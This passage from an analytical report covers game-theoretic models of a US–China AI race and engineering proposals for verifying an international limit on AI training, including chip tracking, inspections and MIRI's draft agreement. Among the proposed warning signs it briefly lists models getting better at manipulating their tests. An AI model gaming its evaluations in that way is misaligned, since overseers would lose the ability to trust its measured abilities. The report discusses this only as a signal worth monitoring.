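and permanent racing by both is stable when

$$\lambda \le (1-g)\alpha.$$

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both results are possible, as in the simple game with L above 1. Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The range between the boundaries is (1 − g)β wide, so the more harm a rival's progress does, the more often the result depends on expectations.

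Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in their model lose only profits in a disaster. A government would presumably also care about its citizens' deaths, which should make restraint easier.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game with the same three ranges. If both sides must pick one policy and keep to it, they develop unsafely when the risk of disaster is below 51.5 per cent and safely when it is above 92.1 per cent. In between, either result is stable. The thresholds are this high partly because a careless developer's disaster does not harm a careful one in that game, so they would be a poor guide to a danger that everybody shares.

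Rivals also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to ban or pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically important work. When the states are almost equally strong, each is most tempted to cut corners, and a race is the most likely result. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races to overtake it. Both find a pause more attractive if they doubt that anyone can build superintelligence.

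Roussel and colleagues conclude that a ban can be in a state's own interest if the state thinks the danger is great enough. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but readers can check the mathematics. Their claim that governments are coming to share this view is weaker, because it relies heavily on open letters and opinion polls, which are indirect evidence of what a government would do in a crisis.

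### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

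Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

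When μ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − 1/n, or 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Each team is less likely to win when there are more teams, so it has less reason to protect a possible success.

If every team knows every other team's ability, the figures rise to 67 and 83 per cent. A team that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, and close races are common. However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting safety. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

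A newer model supports the main result about the number of developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

Armstrong and colleagues' result about information seems to conflict with the case for inspections. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that speeds up unseen can build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint may last only if progress becomes visible soon enough. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and cannot make or enforce an agreement, so they learn only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, so a company that would be found out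 quickly has less to gain from cheating. Publishing each side's progress could therefore be harmful before there is an agreement but help to maintain one afterwards.

### Promises that a change in power would break

Even states with complete information about each other may fail to agree, because whichever becomes stronger may later have reason to break its promise. The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

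Suppose two states, A and B, share something worth 100 a year. They are evenly matched now, but from next year A would win a war nine times out of ten. A war gives the winner everything but permanently destroys a fifth of its value. If B fights now, it can expect half of 80, or 40 a year, for a total of 200 over five years. If B waits, A can offer it as little as 8 a year from next year, because B could expect no more from fighting. Even if A gave B the whole 100 this year, B would get only 132 over the five years. So B attacks, although an equal split would have given each state 250. A would gladly promise an equal split, but B has no reason to believe that A will keep to it once A is stronger.

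*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. State A may soon have a decisive advantage over state B. To keep B from attacking first, A tries to show that it would not use this advantage against B's sovereignty. The problem is more serious if the shift in power is large and sudden. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and if power shifted slowly, the states could adjust their terms in response.

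Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause freezing both sides' capabilities would not solve this, because the states would keep adding chips. In Gan's example, the weaker state is six months behind when both stop. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. With computing power doubling every six months, it would need 8.6 months if it waited a year to cheat, and 5.7 if it waited two. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the other state would have to notice and respond.

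Gan's game has the same structure as the simple one, with payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for successful cheating, 1.0 for mutual racing and 0.6 for waiting while the other races. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must be at least

$$\frac{3.2-2.5}{3.2-1.0} \approx 32\ \text{per cent}.$$

In Gan's model, as the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to search harder to keep the same chance of detecting a violation, so monitoring costs more. After about 19 months, monitoring costs the states more than they gain from the agreement. This happens sooner if the two states are more alike. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause. Under Gan's assumptions, a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or some limit on new chips.

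A greater danger can also weaken an agreement. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, racing from the start carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leading state would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than resume such a race, so its threat to resume is not credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works for only about four months.

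The date depends on what counts as successful cheating. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in the same example the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it resumes development. If only the final result mattered, the weaker state would gain much less by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly measures an agreement's stability by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning.

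### Why inspections are hard to accept

If cheating is the problem, the states could simply let each other look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they usually refuse. They model one state that may arm and another that watches it. Watching closely enough to catch a cheat can also reveal where the weapons are, how good they are and how to attack them. An agreement therefore works only if some level of openness, τ, satisfies

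$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}.$$

If transparency is below τ_min, the inspected state could cheat without much risk of discovery. If it is above τ_max, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it learned. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, so temptation alone cannot explain a failure. Their historical cases fit this account. Iraq, for example, obstructed weapons inspectors even after it had stopped its programmes, because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow its government. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending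 over two centuries. However, Coe and Vaynman chose only a few periods, and hostile governments have other reasons to refuse inspectors.

For AI, the secrets at risk would include model weights, training methods and whatever else runs in the same data centre. Coe and Vaynman treat spending on inspectors as too small to matter, while Gan includes it but omits the exposure of secrets. A real agreement would involve both, so Gan's 19 months may be too long even if every other number is right.

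Some technologies are easier to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Cheating is harder to spot when military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others.

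| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear fuel plants: agreements with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst group, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both armies and businesses will use AI almost everywhere. They suggest that states agree on what they may do with AI instead of what they may build, but then a state can respond only after the harm is done.

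This is a strong argument against a ban on military AI, but a weaker one against a limit on the largest training runs. Such a limit would apply to every developer, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden training runs from permitted ones, but would not have to decide whether a model was for military or civilian use. A technology can also become easier to limit. A missile agreement failed in 1964, when military and civilian rockets looked much the same, and became easier once the military ones went into underground silos. Governments could perhaps make AI easier to limit in a similar way, by requiring large training runs to take place at separate, registered sites.

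### Builders outside the deal

Most of these models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that only a few places have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also uses two players, but acknowledges that private actors and smaller states may take part in the real race. Two players is a fair simplification for the frontier in 2026, but not if an agreement lasts long enough for other developers to catch up.

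Outsiders are easy to add to the simple game. Suppose that while A and B both restrain, somebody else builds the same dangerous system with probability h and exposes both states to the same loss L. The outsider could be a holdout, meaning a state that has not joined the agreement, or a private group. Mutual restraint now pays 3 − hL. Cheating still pays 4 − L − qF if the danger is no greater when a second builder joins in. Each state therefore keeps the agreement when

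$$(1-h)L + qF > 1.$$

Outsiders reduce the part of the danger that the two states can prevent by holding back. With L = 2 and no penalty, the agreement fails once h reaches one half. If an outsider is certain to build the system, the agreement holds only if qF alone exceeds 1. Each state would still be better off with the agreement, getting 3 − L instead of the 1 − L it gets in a race. But each would be tempted to break it, reasoning that the disaster may come anyway.

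If an outsider could also gain power at the two states' expense, causing each to lose S, the right-hand side of the condition becomes 1 + hS. This matters more if the outsider is a holdout with an army than if it is a volunteer network.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a similar result. When μ and e equal 1 and no team knows any team's ability, merging two teams into one removes the risk if there were only two, and lowers it from 80 to 75 per cent if there were five. However, this calculation treats every outsider as equal to the two states, and a private group with a few hundred chips is far from equal to them.

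Such a group is more likely to arrive later, so an agreement may still cause a delay. If methods improve at the middle estimated rate, Marin's compute will be enough in about two years to train a model that now takes 1e26 FLOP. An agreement that stopped the leading companies just short of a dangerous ability might therefore keep that ability from a group like Marin for about two years.

The pause itself could slow outsiders down, because they learn much of what they know from the companies at the frontier. Gan has a formula for how long a follower takes to catch a leader that has stopped:

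$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

Here u is the progress the follower gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes through its own research. A group that is a year behind would need about 31 months if it gets 90 per cent of its progress from the leaders (u = 9), and about 17 months if it gets half from them (u = 1). Gan derived the formula for a rival state whose own research advances at a constant speed, so these figures are only illustrative for a private group.

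Extra time is valuable if somebody uses it to make the eventual system less harmful. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent. If an outsider arrived two years late and used the results, it would bring about 13 per cent of the original danger. With 0.13 in place of h, the two states could keep their agreement without any penalty as long as L exceeded about 1.15. If the outsider ignored the research, the danger would be the same but arrive later.

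In Gan's model, a two-year pause by both states lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the first state to reach the most advanced level can then end the danger from the other's programme. If the weaker state's less careful programme continues anyway, the risk is 79 per cent. A reckless private builder would pose the same problem after the pause.

An agreement achieves very little if the dangerous model is already public or if outsiders were only weeks behind the leading companies. It could even speed outsiders up if researchers who can no longer work at those companies join them and unused chips are sold cheaply. A pause that also stopped safety research would waste most of the time it gained.

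The two states could try to reduce h themselves. The United States and China host most of the world's AI computing power, so together they could deny large clusters to most other builders. An agreement would give both a reason to do so. But a state might also use a private group as cover for cheating, by quietly supplying it with chips and then denying responsibility. That would raise h and lower q, the chance of catching the state.

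### The missing numbers

Researchers can use these models to test whether an argument is logically consistent. The models show that a great enough danger can make it rational for a state not to race, but that a shared danger is not always enough to produce restraint. They cannot predict what the United States and China will do, because most of the numbers in them are assumptions.

The probability of disaster is the most disputed input. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while the typical estimate for human extinction is about 5 per cent. These are opinions about an event that has never happened. If a disaster would reduce a state's payoff by 10 in the simple game, L is 1.5 at a 15 per cent risk and 0.5 at a 5 per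 cent risk. Mutual restraint is stable without a penalty only in the first case.

Nobody has measured what winning would be worth either. The payoffs in Gan's example depend on the values given to survival and strategic control, and Gan says no evidence guides those values. The cost of monitoring is also assumed. Halving it makes the agreement last about 32 months, and doubling it means the states never sign one. For outsiders, h depends on how fast methods improve, which is very uncertain, and on how many groups would try.

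Governments will also act on their own estimates, which may differ. If A believes L is 1.5 and B believes it is 0.5, A would keep an agreement without any inspections, but B would break it unless qF exceeded 0.5. The amount of checking an agreement needs therefore depends on the less worried government's estimate. Persuading that government that the danger is greater could take years, but engineers can work directly on raising q, the chance of catching a cheat.

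## Engineering studies of how an agreement could be checked

A state that limits its own AI developers needs a way to tell whether its rival is doing the same. Finding the rival's data centres is not enough, because the chips inside could be used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four checks. Each state first declares what its large data centres have done. Inspectors then confirm that the declared models came from the declared data and code, that the models have the properties the rules require, that the declared work accounts for all the computing at known sites, and that the state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so improving the other three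 does little good.

This working paper from the research organisation RAND covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Two thousand H100s running efficiently for two months perform about 1e25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller activities because checking them could intrude on ordinary computing, so their methods might miss a run of Marin's size.

### Finding the chips

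*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because almost all advanced chips come from a few factories, while a secret data centre may be hard to spot. Inspectors would take an inventory of chips, compare it with sales records and follow each new chip to its destination.

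The main gap is the chips already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and few of those will have reliable paperwork. Both studies come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival.

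Satellites can find the largest data centres. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, enough to require a substation and give off heat that infrared cameras can see. Some ordinary factories use as much power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. Satellites cannot pick out a hundred H100s, which draw about as much power as 55 American homes.

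Human inspectors could do much of the checking by entering a data centre, counting the chips, installing cameras and returning to confirm that no chips have been removed. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could begin immediately and could often replace devices that engineers have yet to build. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But a government with secrets in its data centres will find inspectors harder to accept than a camera outside the gate.

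A chip could also report roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and each one has to go there and back, so a reply after t milliseconds puts the chip within

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t\ \text{kilometres}$$

of the server. A reply after 5 milliseconds means 500 kilometres at most, which could show that a chip was still in Malaysia without revealing the building. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the answers.

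*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten verification methods by how much cooperation they require. Satellites need little or no cooperation, inspections need the suspected state's consent, and location reports need rules about hardware. Methods that a state can use alone are therefore available first, but they reveal the least about small sites.

### Checking what the chips do

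An honest operator could try to prove that its chips had no time for a forbidden run. It would log all their work, and inspectors would compare the log with the chips' total capacity. An H100 training efficiently performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in a year a site with 100,000 of them could perform

$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

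Even if the log accounted for 99 per cent of this, the remaining 1 per cent would be enough for a dozen training runs the size of Marin's.

The log might also be false. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which inspectors re-run part of the declared work on computers that both states trust. Suppose the site logs its work in pieces of 1e20 FLOP, each taking the whole site about a second, and disguises a run of 1e24 FLOP as something permitted. About 10,000 of the year's 31.5 million pieces are then false. If inspectors re-run k pieces at random, they catch at least one false piece with probability

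$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10{,}000}{31{,}500{,}000}\right)^{k},$$

which reaches 90 per cent at about 7,300 pieces. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could re-run that many in eight and a half days.

The computing is therefore affordable. The difficulty is that each government has to trust the cluster not to leak the secrets it processes or give false answers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also say that detecting records crafted to pass such tests still needs research.

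Other methods would restrict or measure the chips from outside. Scher and Thiergart favour slow connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to everything else. A full update for a 72-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits per number, is 72 gigabytes, as much data as about 18 billion tokens of text. A slow link could carry customers' questions and answers but would make ordinary training across many groups impractically inefficient. It would limit reinforcement learning less, because most machines in that process produce only text.

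Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from usable now to speculative. Cloud billing records and rough power monitoring are usable now. On-chip meters that count a chip's operations still need research, although a treaty between rivals would need them much more than a domestic law would.

One design for a meter scatters 10,000 tiny circuits across the chip, each able to stop the chip when its computing allowance runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Another design seals the AI chip in a case with a separate guard processor. This is easier to protect, but the whole scheme depends on one device, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them.

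Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 1e26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 2.4e23 by mid-2032, half of what Covenant-72B used. Devices added to existing chips might arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Ansari argues that a device doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that an inspector would find, as with the IAEA's seals.

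Researchers differ in how optimistic they sound about verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could check many agreements without speculative new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. One of its schemes combines purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could circumvent the verification devices until engineers make much more progress.

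The two positions are compatible, because a design can be plausible long before Chinese and American intelligence agencies have both tried to defeat a device built from it. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, and recommended pilot projects and staged attacks. Even the software for recognising AI training has been tried only on cooperative users in the tests Ansari cites.

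### People who might talk

Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new hardware. A large secret run takes researchers, technicians and builders, and any of them might report it. If n people know about the run and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance that somebody does is

$$1 - (1-p)^{n}.$$

DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 authors. If each person on a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure would be 86 per cent with 199 people but only 18 per cent with 20.

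This calculation can be badly misleading. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff but only one crucial defector. People do not decide independently whether to speak out when a state selects them for loyalty and watches them afterwards. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families to make whistleblowing more likely, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of such schemes as unclear.

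### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest published design is the draft agreement by Scher, Barnett and colleagues. They think superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods could well kill everyone, so their agreement would stop progress towards it for as long as safety research needed, possibly decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council with only those two members at first.

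Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could train a model with more than 1e24 FLOP. A run between 1e22 and 1e24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would allow only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The limit is low, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists another proposal with the same limit and one from the campaign group PauseAI with a limit of 1e25.

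People could not use more than 1e23 FLOP to train an older model further. The draft leaves people largely free to run these models because in August 2025 none seemed able to do much AI research by itself. If newer models can, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them, and Scher and colleagues don't know how hard that would be.

The ban on large training runs would be hard to enforce if people could keep large clusters privately, so any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete a run of 1e24 FLOP, and how long Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to take to register those clusters.

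| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 1e24 FLOP | Expected time to register such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 100 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For all but the largest sites, the authorities would find a cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run, which leaves almost no margin for a slow start. The schedule also conflicts with the draft's text, which gives states 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into a monitored facility. The scheme is probably weakest at around 100 chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters below that size may be quite difficult to find, and one with 100 chips could break the ban in four months.

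Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and production would stop wherever they could not do so. In the monitored facilities, they would check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use and re-running some of the work. If those methods failed, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This requirement makes the agreement workable before the better devices exist, but millions of people would lose useful services if the monitoring failed.

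The restrictions on research are the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them too. They include them because better training methods would let developers build more capable models within the legal compute limit. If methods improved threefold a year, after five years a legal run of 1e24 FLOP would produce a model that now takes 2.4e26 FLOP, about half of Grok 4's compute. At sixfold a year, the figure would be 7.8e27 FLOP, far beyond any known run. States would therefore ban research on more efficient training of general models, training across many sites and better AI chips, as well as teaching or publishing such research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

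To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 relevant researchers, few enough for officials to plausibly track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A government could discourage most of them by cutting off funding and publication, but it would find it much harder to notice a small team with an unusual idea and ordinary computers.

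Under the procedure for surprise inspections, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The other side could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating, but it would still not know what was in the building. The clause is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also allows challenge inspections, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

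Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI abilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a government could misuse its new powers over computing and researchers. They argue that a private company in control of a superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to come soon without the agreement. A reader who thinks it is decades away would see little benefit in accepting the surveillance.

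### What the draft would mean for private groups

Marin's 535-billion-parameter run would have been illegal because it was two and a half times the limit. INTELLECT-1, Snowball, Consilience and Covenant-72B would have needed inspectors to approve their runs in person. A non-profit with a single cluster could in principle apply for this approval, but a volunteer network has no single site for inspectors to visit, and its training method would itself count as restricted research. Marin would also have to stop publishing improvements to its recipe.

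Altering a public model would remain legal almost everywhere. Fine-tuning Marin's model to follow a doctrine takes about 1.4e19 FLOP, 700 times below the level that would draw any scrutiny. The memory limit on unmonitored clusters, 1,280 gigabytes, would stop a group from privately running Kimi K3, which needs about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, but not GLM-5.2, which needs about 744 at 8 bits. Even the strictest published design would therefore leave most religious movements and criminal gangs free to alter a public model and run it privately, which is probably what they would do anyway.

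The police would deal with small clusters. Scher and colleagues think satellites and power data are useless for finding 100 chips, so they rely on compulsory registration, sales records, undercover operations and monitoring of the black market. They would also pay owners to hand over their chips, or to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Software updates that make chips report their location would work better against private owners than against governments, which could defeat them more easily. An owner could still refuse the update.

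These tools would probably reach most businesses and universities, which have accountants and lawyers. They would be less likely to reach a group that had bought 100 chips for cash before the agreement, though such a group would need the kind of secrecy that hindered Aum Shinrikyo.

### Which losses governments could undo

Barnett uses MIRI's regime as a standard and asks what could make it permanently unachievable. He lists 15 developments in four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

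| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | States lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Compute thresholds | | Training across many sites improves; limits on research fail | Methods keep improving; a much cheaper kind of AI appears |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can spread by itself |
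| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states | |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Barnett counts a refusal of inspections as reversible because leaders can change their minds, but Soviet leaders took four decades to do so. The general pattern is still convincing, because a government can reverse a policy but knowledge and copied files stay in circulation.

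A builder could spread training over many small sites and use a great deal of compute without any one cluster exceeding the limit. Barnett proposes wider surveillance and a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters.

The paper recommends five steps that governments could take now: locate existing chips, keep chip-making in a few countries, fund research into chip monitoring, require developers to report their models' abilities, and start talks between the United States and China, in which the two could exchange the locations of their large data centres. Barnett also recommends that states limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from cloud companies. This may be the most important recommendation for an independent lab, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within hours.

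Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. This argument is reasonable for cheap measures such as counting chips, but weaker for expensive ones, because a deadline that nobody can recognise in advance could be used to justify almost any precaution at any time.

### Agreed warning signs

Wagman proposes a looser arrangement, without a permanent limit on compute. The United States and China would agree in advance on a list of warning signs, and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when the signs appear. The list might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, sharp gains in biological or hacking skill, unusual jumps in chip use, and changes that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing. Developers would have to slow or stop before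 a model reached the dangerous ability.

The proposal draws on the global effort against money laundering, whose central body is the Financial Action Task Force. Its members include the United States and China. Without a treaty, they write common standards, send experts to examine each other's laws and enforcement, and publish lists of countries that fall short. Banks then treat payments from a listed country with more suspicion, which costs that country money. In an earlier column, Wagman (2026) urged governments to involve people experienced in coordinating between parties that distrust each other.

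Rivals might be more willing to sign such a pact than MIRI's draft, since it would restrict them little until a warning sign appeared. It would also avoid the problem that compute thresholds go out of date as methods improve. But inspectors would find the warning signs harder to check than chip counts, because only the company knows how much of its research its models do. A state close to an important breakthrough would also have a strong reason to dispute the signs. The independent evaluators that Amodei proposes placing inside companies could provide some of the evidence, though Wagman points out that they would not be enough by themselves to reassure a foreign government.

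Controls on money laundering also fail often. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of criminal money. The controls may still be worth having because they make crime more expensive, but an AI agreement might fail if even one training run went undetected. And the task force mostly examines how governments police private banks, while in AI the government itself may cheat.

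Wagman's system would do little about a private group that trains in secret, because such a group would not report warning signs. The part of the banking system most relevant to these groups is the duty to report suspicious customers, and cloud companies could take on a similar duty.

### Whether rivals would let inspectors in

All these plans face the objection that great powers will refuse to let a rival inspect them closely enough. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today. Military data centres and secret research programmes are the hardest sites to check, and even a state that was complying with the agreement there would struggle to prove it.

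MIRI's draft allows fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. This makes the agreement easier to sign but weakens checks where a government would be most likely to cheat. Barnett suggests partly compensating with satellite images, studies of power lines and records of chip sales. These could reveal a large hidden data centre, but not what an acknowledged one was doing.

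The usual answer to the objection is that the nuclear arms treaty START allowed inspections. Barnett thinks leaders might let inspectors in again if they thought inspections were the only way to avoid a catastrophe. If so, fear of AI would matter more than engineering, and the devices would only determine how much leaders could do once they were afraid. Even then, some rules might not be achievable. *Verification for International AI Governance* reports severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. It also finds that states could check some agreements with existing hardware, so they could make a modest first agreement before solving the hardest problems.

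### States that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join. In return, members could own large clusters, buy new chips and keep using existing models under supervision. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but is not a member of the UN, could accept inspections through a special arrangement like the one it already has with the IAEA.

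States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If that were not enough, members could also stop them from renting chips or using AI services from abroad. Denying new chips works slowly, because a holdout could keep using the chips it already had. With 10,000 H100s, it could finish a training run of 1e24 FLOP in a little more than a day. But chips usually last only a few years, so a country that could not make its own would gradually lose the ability to do large training runs.

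A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A small country might comply under pressure, though North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions. It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying.

Sanctions and visa bans would normally come next. As a last resort under the draft, a member could sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, and the other members should not treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues say most treaties leave such threats unstated, but they think stating them deters better. They cite precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

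The legal basis for attacking a training site is doubtful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Force can also destroy a known site but leave inspectors knowing less about the rest. Some historians think the 1981 raid pushed Iraq into the larger, hidden programme that inspectors later missed, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes in 2025.

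The draft would permit an attack based on "credible evidence", and governments have been badly wrong about such evidence before, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A mistake involving a country with nuclear weapons could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to carry out the threat, but expects that any government frightened enough to stop its own developers would also be frightened enough to stop somebody else's. That may be true against a weak state, but a holdout with nuclear weapons would know that few governments would bomb a nuclear power over a training run.

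The clause on force also covers private groups. An air strike could destroy a movement's data centre in a state outside the agreement, but would be useless against a volunteer network whose chips are in homes and rented server rooms in a dozen countries. Stopping that network would depend on the police in each country.

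## What governments have agreed and refused so far

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Neither had agreed to any limit on how capable its companies' models may become. Larger groups of countries have signed much more, but almost all of it is voluntary.

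### Four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the danger together. This led to the series of scientific reports that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The declaration imposed no duties, so there was no compliance to verify.

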